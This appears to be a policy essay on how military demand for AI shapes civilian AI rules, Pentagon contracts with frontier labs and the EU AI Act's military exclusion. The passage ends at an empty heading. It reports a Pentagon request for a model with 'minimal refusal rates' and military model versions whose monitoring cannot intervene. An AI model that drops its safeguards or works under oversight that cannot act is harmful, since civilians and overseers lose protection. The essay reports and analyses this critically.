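# How military demand for AI affects commercial AI regulation and international agreements

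## How military demand could change civilian AI rules

Armed forces now buy much of their artificial intelligence from companies whose main customers are civilians. In 1960, during the Cold War, US defence spending paid for 36% of the world's research and development, according to *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (Sargent and Gallo, 2021), a study for the research service of the US Congress. By 2019 its share was 3.1%. The share fell even though the US government's research budget more than doubled in real terms, because American business raised its own to more than fifteen times the 1960 level and research spending grew faster elsewhere than in the United States. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, must now court innovation rather than drive it, as *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (War on the Rocks, 2026)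 put it.

Private companies have dominated AI since the rise of modern neural networks, whereas government laboratories led the way on nuclear technology and a Pentagon research agency produced the early internet (Egan, Michaels and Withers 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*). The military mostly rents the AI it uses. One example in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) is the Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use to choose targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but the software company Palantir owns it, and language models from Anthropic and OpenAI run inside it. Versions of those models also answer questions for students and write code for banks. Military demand, meaning what armed forces and intelligence agencies want from AI, therefore affects the same companies that legislators and diplomats are trying to regulate.

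### Dual use, procurement and the force of rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a letter, find a flaw in computer code or summarise intelligence reports. Technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual use. A rule about the model itself affects every customer, but lawmakers can exempt the army from a rule about particular uses. A clause that puts military, defence or national-security uses outside a law or agreement is called a military exclusion.

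The conditions that officials write into government purchasing (procurement) contracts have legal force, but only over the parties who sign, as the procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman (2026) stresses in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She calls the American habit of settling AI policy this way "regulation by contract". A statute, by contrast, binds everyone within its scope. A February 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that if one supplier refuses a use, the government can buy from another, so only legislation outlasts a change of supplier or president.

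Voluntary commitments carry no legal penalty. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they assess risk and to hold back models that crossed thresholds the companies themselves considered intolerable. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary information-sharing between labs and the US government to prove insufficient as the disadvantages of openness grow. Such promises can still gain some force, because courts often consider industry standards, including non-binding ones, when deciding whether a company was negligent. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) bases part of its programme on this, with voluntary guidance first and formal technical standards later.

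### Two views of the armed forces' influence

The critical view comes from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a society should decide how much danger it will accept from a technology before engineers certify it as safe. Their model is nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and he held that in a democracy the engineer's job ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has set such a limit for AI, and that companies instead use tests they chose themselves while citing an arms race with China to justify haste.

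Military demand for AI could harm civilians in two ways. Military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so weaker military standards may lead to weaker civilian ones. Company secrecy and military classification can also combine to prevent outsiders from checking either the model or how it is used. The first effect matters more for commercial regulation, but it would take specific cases to show that military standards have set such precedents for AI.

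Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that militaries have in some ways a stronger incentive than any other institution to get AI governance right, though speed and human control conflict in practice (*Governing AI That's Designed to Kill*, The Road to Accountable AI podcast, 2026). One reason is that an unreliable weapon endangers its own user. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) observe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that commanders field only what has passed a test they trust.

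Horowitz discusses military uses, but Zelikow and colleagues extend the argument to products for the public. They contend that governments need their own means of evaluating frontier models, including with classified data, because companies should not grade their own work. Published findings from these evaluations could then shape guidance, court judgments and eventually technical standards.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a military buyer wants the same things from a model as the public does. Both want it to resist hackers and refuse to help with biological weapons. But a defence ministry has less reason to care whether a hiring tool discriminates, and it may want surveillance abilities that many citizens would like to ban. Security institutions could therefore build real oversight of some dangers and none of others, in which case both views would be partly right.

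### Faster development

Military demand could speed up AI development by leading governments to help commercial labs get money, electricity, chips and building permits. Labs could then train larger models, or train them sooner, than private investment alone would allow. Zelikow and colleagues list all four kinds of help among the matters that a security partnership would have to settle. Ben Buchanan, who crafted the Biden administration's AI strategy, and Tantum Collins called for a similar "grand bargain" between industry and state in a late 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs. Officials who see a lab as a national asset may also defend it against lawsuits or foreign regulators.

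If defence support speeds up commercial AI development, labs that win it should then expand their computing or bring forward releases, and should pull ahead of similar labs without it. Otherwise, they would be building on the same scale anyway, and on money alone this sceptical view is stronger. Egan and colleagues cite expected investment of up to $320 billion in 2025 by Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Tillipman notes that the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic that year had a ceiling of $200 million. Defence support is more likely to have an effect through help with power and permits, which is harder to price.

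### Weaker regulation

Military demand could weaken civilian AI rules in three ways. Lawmakers may write a military exclusion so broadly that it covers a commercial model because the army is one of its customers. They may also accept the race argument, the claim that a country must not restrain its AI developers because a rival would gain the lead. Finally, a government that cannot do without a supplier may hesitate to punish it. The Trump administration did bar Anthropic from federal contracts despite relying on its models, but it did so because the company restricted military use, not because it broke a safety rule. Eight months later, in October 2026, Toh and Mullins found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for those models.

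If this account is right, we would expect legislators to cite defence needs when they cut regulatory duties on civilian products, and regulators to be more lenient with defence suppliers than with other firms. The account would be less plausible if exclusions covered only military use and the civilian version of the same model remained fully regulated, or if security officials asked for more control.

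*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a presidential order of June 2, 2026 that lets the National Security Agency, the US electronic-intelligence service, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then submit those models for government review before release. Although the scheme is voluntary, it moves away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, sees control over AI policy shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, with officials also considering restrictions on open-source models. Military demand might therefore lead to tighter control under less public law, rather than simply weaker regulation.

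### Harder agreements

An agreement to limit AI requires each government to reveal something about its AI and give up capabilities it might want. Armed forces have reasons to resist both. They keep their systems secret, suspect rivals of hiding more, and dislike ruling out a capability before they know its value. Dual use also complicates verification, or checking that the other parties comply, because inspectors in a civilian data centre might see military work there.

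If military demand is the obstacle to international agreements on AI, states should sign commitments on civilian AI more readily than on military AI, and those with the most advanced military programmes should be the last to sign. If the obstacle is something else, talks on civilian AI should stall about as often. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) finds that international responses to AI of every kind are overwhelmingly non-binding. He recalls that governments at a 2024 UN summit had no appetite for an ambitious new institution and no money for one. Military demand may still play a part, because a government may refuse limits on civilian models with later military uses in mind.

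### Greater governance capacity

Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, access, information and legal powers that a government needs to oversee AI. Defence and intelligence agencies can supply experts with security clearances and sites for testing dangerous abilities. The conditions they attach to their large budgets can also become de facto rules beyond military systems, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, explains how in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). If several large buyers set similar conditions, manufacturers have good commercial reasons to meet them across their whole product range, much as firms outside Europe often follow EU rules. She is writing about defence manufacturers, but a commercial lab that earns most of its revenue from civilian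 customers might instead build a separate military version.

Defence law also gives governments power over AI companies. The US Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, even when other bills fail. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, including a common framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses and security standards for its AI contractors. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, would go further by using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial support for national defence. The act would allow the president to survey labs every quarter about their most capable models, including unreleased ones, and to give labs a defence against antitrust suits if they agreed with each other to hold dangerous models back.

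Real capacity would mean funded offices, tests that delay or change a release, and findings that reach civilian regulators. Duties without staff, contract terms that remove safeguards, and test results that outsiders cannot challenge would all be evidence against it. Lawfare raised this last danger in July 2026 about evaluations controlled by security agencies.

The early signs for AI testing and oversight inside the Pentagon are poor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, Kane and Chaudhry report. A year later, the department went from one to eight suppliers of frontier AI on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluation. By August 2026, it had missed the deadlines for three bodies that Congress authorised to test and oversee AI.

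Military contract terms have begun to spread to civilian agencies, but they loosen limits on AI use, which is not the direction Allenhöfer hopes for. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, which removes any restrictions suppliers set beyond those in the law. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has since proposed a similar requirement.

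### Explanations without the military

All of these outcomes can also have causes that have little to do with the military, most obviously profit. Chesterman remarks that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal in practice. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Palantir sells to the armed forces and would gain from faster purchasing, so his remark fits a security motive and a commercial one equally well. It helps to ask whether companies with no defence sales are lobbying for the same change.

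Economic competition also makes governments fear that regulation will leave them behind. Chesterman's example of a country that regulated too soon is the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. The worry was much the same as today's worry about AI, although no weapon was at stake. Where economic rivalry is the main motive, governments are likely to worry as much about losing business to allies as to military adversaries.

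Some politicians dislike regulation in general. Three days into his second term, President Trump ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and his government has since been cutting back procurement rules for goods of every kind. The most useful evidence comes from decisions where ideology and security favor opposite policies, such as the June 2026 order. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes that order as an attempt to reconcile opposition to regulation with serious risks to national security. Ideology alone is unlikely to have produced a government review of new models.

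Alliance politics mainly affects international agreements. About sixty countries endorsed the closing document at each of the first two summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024. Only thirty-five endorsed the third, in 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The documents were unenforceable and mostly asked for things like compliance with the laws of war, so the drop is weak evidence that armed forces are refusing limits. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute it to a wider geopolitical split, especially between the United States and Europe, which made governments wary of signing principles that a great power might oppose.

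## Pentagon contracts and the pace of AI development

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four commercial labs: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The labs were to develop "agentic" AI for military and office work. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gives the example of a holiday, which a chatbot can plan but an agent can also book with your credit card.

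These contracts put defence money directly into the companies that train frontier AI models, but the sums are far too small to have much effect on the pace of training.

### Ceilings and actual commitments

A contract's ceiling is the most the government may pay, while an obligation is money it has legally committed but may not yet have paid. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contract records, put the Pentagon's obligations to OpenAI at $2.0 million as of March 31, 2026, more than nine months into a two-year agreement. That is 1% of the ceiling, and the Pentagon had committed nearly all of that $2.0 million on the first day. Anthropic's contract also began with an obligation of $1,999,998, according to HigherGov. The rest depended on options that the Pentagon might never use, as Breaking Defense noted at the time. The Pentagon may also pay for classified work through agreements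 that don't appear in a public database, so $2 million is a minimum.

Even the contract ceilings look small compared with what the labs raise elsewhere. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The four ceilings total $800 million, about 1% of that amount, and Anthropic's own ceiling is about a quarter of 1%.

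The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million about every 26 hours. It also had $131 billion on hand before the share sale.

The labs' spending plans are larger still. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, based on Anthropic's share-offering documents, while Mowshowitz put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both totals cover years ahead and may not include the same things, but even the lower one is more than 500 times the combined ceilings of the four Pentagon contracts.

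The Pentagon's AI spending as a whole is much bigger than these four contracts. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, looked at new federal contracts that mention AI in their descriptions:

| Period of contracts | Money obligated | Potential value | Defense Department's share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
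| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

These figures are totals for each period, not yearly budgets. The second period is about ten months longer than the first, which accounts for some of the growth, and officials may also have started describing work as "AI" that they would once have called software. I doubt either explains most of the tenfold rise in obligations.

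However, most of that money does not go directly to frontier labs. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists the leading firms by contract value as Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC. Some of the money reaches the labs indirectly, through defence contractors that build products on their models, so the military is a better customer than the $2 million figure suggests. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 revenue depended on work for the Defense Department alone, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. Rao had reason to choose a high estimate, because he was arguing that the government had harmed the company. But even $900 million would be only about 3% of what Anthropic earned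 in the second and third quarters of the year, based on Mowshowitz's figures.

### What the labs agreed to do

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Besides payment, all four agreements set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the labs test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on Pentagon strategy, join simulated crises, and forecast the risks of their own future models.

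One stated purpose of the contracts was to refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could change what models are good at, because a lab that receives a military benchmark has a target it would otherwise lack, and progress on that target might carry over to civilian products. The stated purpose is weaker evidence that the contracts make models arrive sooner, since the labs already have many commercial reasons to improve at cybersecurity and analysis.

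Later amendments expanded the work, but the government redacted the descriptions of what it was buying. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at the commands that run operations. Those engineers help the armed forces use a finished model, so they probably do little to help OpenAI develop the next one faster.

The records also include a document in which the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a military request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI said that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation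 within hours.

Whichever account is right, the request was for a special military version, which Anthropic already had. The Pentagon has used its Claude Gov models since March 2025, with fewer usage restrictions than the commercial product and a monitoring system that cannot intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Separate versions help a lab satisfy the Pentagon without changing what it sells to everyone else. They also weaken the case that military demand sets the course of commercial AI, for better or worse.

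### The push to field models quickly

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 prioritized speed. Best known for its "any lawful use" rule, the strategy also gave officials 30 days from the public release of the latest commercial models to deploy them. The Pentagon was trying to shorten its own delay in adopting models, but the labs' commercial schedules still determined when new ones became available.

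More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil, an internal portal to commercial AI, by May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Even such wide use may bring in little revenue, because labs have offered the government access at nominal prices. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that all three branches of government could have Anthropic's Claude for $1. In March 2026, Anthropic offered to supply the Pentagon and other national-security users at nominal cost.

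On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. SiliconANGLE and Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) both listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI. Kane and Chaudhry later counted eight. Anthropic was not among them because the government had designated it a supply-chain risk.

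The seven companies include chipmakers and cloud providers as well as model developers. For most of them, the Pentagon is one large customer among many. Its business might matter more to Reflection AI, which had raised $2 billion the year before, a fraction of what the leading labs have raised. If defence contracts speed up any developer, it is more likely to be a young company trying to catch up than OpenAI or Google.

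Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was rushing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October while starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had already called the company's February agreement "definitely rushed".

There is good evidence that the military is adopting AI quickly, but not that labs train or release models earlier to suit it. The Intercept describes no contract term that requires this, although the redactions could hide one.

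### Permits, clearances and investors

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made data centres and stronger power grids one of its three pillars. The same month, the president signed an order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that told the Pentagon to look for sites on military bases that it could lease to developers. The armed forces could therefore speed up construction by leasing out land.

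It is much less clear how much military demand has sped up data centre construction so far. Denford and colleagues could not work out how much federal money goes towards building data centres, and they note that projects also need approval from local governments. The motive for easing permits is also mixed, since an administration interested only in economic growth would want to ease them too. More convincing evidence would be a data centre that opened early because it was on a military base, or a permit that officials granted on security grounds after refusing it on ordinary ones.

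Security clearances have a clearer effect, but on competition rather than the pace of development. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. This gave the company a head start, since its models were the first on classified military networks, as Toh and Mullins recount. A clearance determines who can sell to the Pentagon, and a slow process protects companies that already have one, but a clearance does not give a lab more chips or better training methods. Anthropic's head start was also short, since the Pentagon approved many rivals in May 2026.

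A defence contract might also reassure investors that the government stands behind a company. Anthropic's exclusion is a rough test of this. Rao warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. Eight months later, Anthropic carried out its $81 billion share sale. Its revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third. Mowshowitz saw a slowdown in that figure, but attributed it mainly to rivals' stronger models.

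This test is flawed because a federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026, so the investors who bought shares in November were not buying into a company under an active ban. Anthropic might also have raised more without the dispute. Still, it kept growing very fast after losing the Pentagon's approval for half a year, which is hard to reconcile with the view that this approval is important for raising capital.

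### When the military bought every chip

Military demand has driven a commercial technology before. The integrated circuit, a chip that combines several electronic components on one piece of silicon, went on sale in the early 1960s. John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), a Brookings study of the semiconductor industry, gives the share of US production that went to defence buyers, a category that includes the space programme:

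| Year | Defence share of US integrated-circuit production | Average price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 37% | $2.33 |

At $50 each, chips were too expensive for most civilian products. The designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft were willing to pay that much because they needed small, light, reliable guidance computers. Their orders gave manufacturers a reason to build production lines, and with practice the manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply. The price fell by more than 95% in six years. As it fell, more civilian buyers entered the market, and by 1967 they were buying more than half of the output.

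The military could steer the chip industry because it was the first customer and, for a time, the only one. A manufacturer that disliked the military's specifications had nobody else to sell to. Military orders also funded the industry while chips were too expensive for the civilian market, which would probably have developed later without them.

Frontier AI labs had civilian customers before military ones. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business leaders at AI firms about what would make the Pentagon a more attractive customer. They were interested in its business despite its purchasing rules. Bowne recommends greater use of flexible prototype agreements, the type that four of the labs signed in 2025. Because the Pentagon has to adapt its contracts to attract these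 firms, it is poorly placed to dictate what they build.

Suppliers can also refuse or leave Pentagon work, as two companies that did not depend on defence sales to survive have done. Toh and Mullins write that Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for analysing battlefield data with AI, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

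The comparison with chips works better for some other AI companies. Governments supplied about 53.7% of Palantir's revenue in 2025, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. That is close to the defence share of chip production in 1966. Customers who provide that much revenue can shape what Palantir builds. But Palantir's military platform runs on language models that other companies train, so these customers influence frontier development only indirectly.

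The Pentagon could become a much more important customer for the labs. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government spends about $140 billion a year on technology of all kinds. If a tenth of that went to Anthropic, it would equal roughly a fifth of the company's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate. Spending on that scale, which would far exceed the contracts of 2025 and 2026, could influence which models a lab trains and when.

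### Small contracts and political influence

A contract too small to matter financially can still matter politically. The 2025 agreements gave the labs a formal role in advising the Pentagon, and Google was asked in its agreement to "inform" the department's strategy on frontier AI. The labs' willingness to sell access for $1 also suggests they expected something besides immediate revenue, though that could just be larger sales later.

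The labs' role in forecasting risk is the most troubling part of the contracts for regulation. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this role is a conflict of interest. If officials come to rely on the labs' account of which risks matter, they may repeat it when they advise on civilian rules. The contracts make this possible, but their terms alone don't show that it has happened.

So far, the clearest examples of leverage are of the government's leverage over AI labs. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that xAI won its contract in July 2025, soon after President Trump had threatened, during a public quarrel with Musk, to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Anthropic's contract did not protect it from the government. Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters that Anthropic executives estimated blacklisting could cut the company's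 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract. Labs that see this may become more careful about criticising the government, whatever they think of its AI policy.

To show that military contracts give AI labs influence, researchers would have to connect a lab's defence work to a particular decision. For example, a lab's advice to the Pentagon might reappear in a bill or an agency's rules, or companies with military contracts might win an exemption that similar companies without them were denied. The most direct evidence could be hard to obtain because the agreements allow the labs to brief the Pentagon in classified settings.

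## The EU AI Act and other agreements that exclude military use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most far-reaching AI law in force. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as policing and hiring, and regulates the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. It also excludes military use. A badly drafted exclusion could exempt much of the AI industry from civilian law.

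The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on what an AI system is for, so a commercial lab does not escape the Act by selling to an army. The exclusion for national security, which governments added during the negotiations, is a bigger weakness because national security is hard to separate from ordinary police work.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption applies whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor.

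The AI Act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military use. Under *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, a system supplied for both military and civilian use is not exempt. (Judges use recitals to interpret an article, but not to overrule it.) A company that sells translation software to both armies and hospitals must therefore comply with the Act, but the Act does not restrict an army's military use of the software.

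Under the recital, the Act also applies to military systems used for civilian, humanitarian, police or public-security work, even temporarily. Whoever uses a system this way must make sure that it complies.

The legal basis for the AI Act's military exclusion is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For defence, the Act's recitals add that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the international rules that would then apply, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. They doubt that these rules are an effective deterrent, since international tribunals act years after the event, if at all.

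### How the clause widened

The exclusion changed several times between the first proposal and the final law:

| Version | What it excluded |
|---|---|
| European Commission, April 2021 | Systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes |
| Council of the EU (the member states), draft of November 2021 | Systems developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes |
| Council, agreed position of December 2022 | Systems for military, defence or national security activities, whoever carries them out, without the word "exclusively" |
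| European Parliament, June 2023 | The Commission's wording, unchanged |
| Final Act, 2024 | The Council's three purposes and its "whoever carries them out", but with "exclusively" restored |

The military exclusion was there from the start, and the institutions hardly argued about it. Their fight was over national security.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. On November 18, 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. A source on the Parliament's side called the exclusion one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said that Parliament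 lost, though the return of "exclusively" suggests that it did not lose completely.

France's other requests suggest that it was thinking mainly of surveillance at home. In May 2023, its constitutional court approved AI-powered video surveillance for the Paris Olympics. That November, the government asked to remain able to use signs of religion or politics, such as a badge, to search for people involved in violent extremism. It also warned that companies might move to places with less regard for fundamental rights if the EU restricted these technologies too tightly.

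In the minutes that Maggiore and colleagues quote, no government asks to exempt general-purpose models because armies use them. France, Germany and Italy did resist binding rules on such models in November 2023, but they did so to protect European AI companies from foreign competition. The final Act imposes duties on general-purpose models despite their resistance.

Civil-society groups objected early. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) responded to the November 2021 draft with a paper, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and five other groups endorsed. ECNL pointed out that the EU treaties do not define "military purposes" and asked, for example, whether an army on a peacekeeping mission could use a system that identifies people from a distance and reads their emotions. It proposed limiting the exclusion to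 operations with military or defence implications under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also opposed any blanket exemption for national security and wanted each exception to be necessary, proportionate and subject to EU law.

The paper warned mainly that governments could revive banned systems by labelling them as national-security tools. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold nominally for national security and that governments allegedly also used for law enforcement. By September 2023, ECNL had also toughened its position on the armed forces. With the campaign Stop Killer Robots, it argued in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that even military systems should undergo risk and impact assessments before and during use. The negotiators accepted neither proposal.

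### One model, three users

Suppose a lab sells a general-purpose model to the European public. A contractor adapts it so that an army can use intercepted messages to profile enemy fighters. A police force then borrows the army's version to profile members of a drug gang.

| Step | Who has duties under the Act | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the public | The lab | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | In force |
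| Army version | Nobody, as far as the army's system is concerned | None under the Act. The laws of war, national law and the contract still apply | The lab's duties for the original model continue |
| Police use | The police force, because it changed the purpose | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records, ensure human oversight, accuracy and security | Bans in force; high-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 |

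A model is the trained network itself, whereas a system is a product built with it. Article 2(3) excludes military "AI systems" but does not mention models, although the Act's exclusion for scientific research mentions both. On a literal reading, the lab keeps its duties for the model whatever the army does with it.

A model that a lab trains for a single army and sells to nobody else could arguably fall outside the Act. The same article says that the Act must not affect the member states' powers over national security, and regulating such a model might do so. Even without a military exclusion, the Act would generally not apply to versions of models that American labs sell only to the US government, because the labs have not put those versions on the European market.

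According to Constantino and van der Linden, the system would probably count as high-risk once the police took it over, and it would then need a CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. Only some police uses are high-risk. The Act's list includes profiling suspects, for example, but not drafting letters.

The police force may find it difficult to comply, because it would have to document a system whose training data might be secret. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that a check at this stage comes too late for regulators to examine how developers gathered data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already face procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. But those standards mainly establish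 whether a system works for an army, and are unlikely to show whether it treats one ethnic group of suspects worse than another.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as national security. A drug gang is a matter for the police, but a terrorist cell could involve both police and intelligence services. In its 2020 judgment *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice tried to distinguish national security from public security. As the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a threat to national security must be severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas threats to public security are general and permanent. A company can hardly apply that test when it puts a product on sale, because nobody yet knows which threats the buyer will face. ECNL adds that developers will not build separate tools for drug investigations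 and bomb threats.

The same judgment may threaten the exclusion itself. Vogiatzoglou reads it as limiting the national-security exception to what governments do without private companies, while Article 2(3) covers private companies too. Judgments that interpret the treaties outrank an ordinary EU law, so the Court could narrow the clause. Constantino and van der Linden also conclude that the treaty did not require the EU to exclude national security or defence. The member states evidently disagree. The 2020 case concerned telecoms companies that governments had forced to keep customers' data, and judges might treat a contractor who willingly builds software for an intelligence service differently. The Court has not yet ruled on Article 2(3).

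### Whether the gap spreads

Critics of the exclusion fear that technology will be developed without safeguards for military use and then move into civilian life. Some of the conditions for this exist. Besliu describes two projects with money from the European Defence Fund: FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects, Hensoldt and Indra, also develop dual-use AI. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to these systems after the projects end, and the Commission says the fund's role stops at research and development.

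None of this shows a system passing from an excluded use to a civilian one. Hensoldt says that nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Pegasus, a security tool, did spread, but that scandal came before the Act. ECNL and other groups want the Commission to act against the Hungarian government's facial recognition, which they argue breaks the Act's ordinary rules. The Hungarian authorities have not invoked the national-security exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*.

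Other laws also cover some of what the AI Act exempts. According to Verfassungsblog, EU data-protection law still applies when an intelligence service uses personal data that a private company or the police first collected. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, saying that most oversight starts only after a violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

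For now, a delay to many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems leaves a larger gap in the rules for police than the military exclusion does. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. A police force that borrowed an army's system today would have to comply with the Act's bans and data-protection law, but not with the high-risk duties in the table. Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* describes a further exemption, until at least 2031, for high-risk systems that public authorities use.

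Lawmakers' official reasons for the delay were late technical standards, unprepared national authorities and rising costs, none of which related to defence. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards by October 2026. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

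### The price of a civilian law

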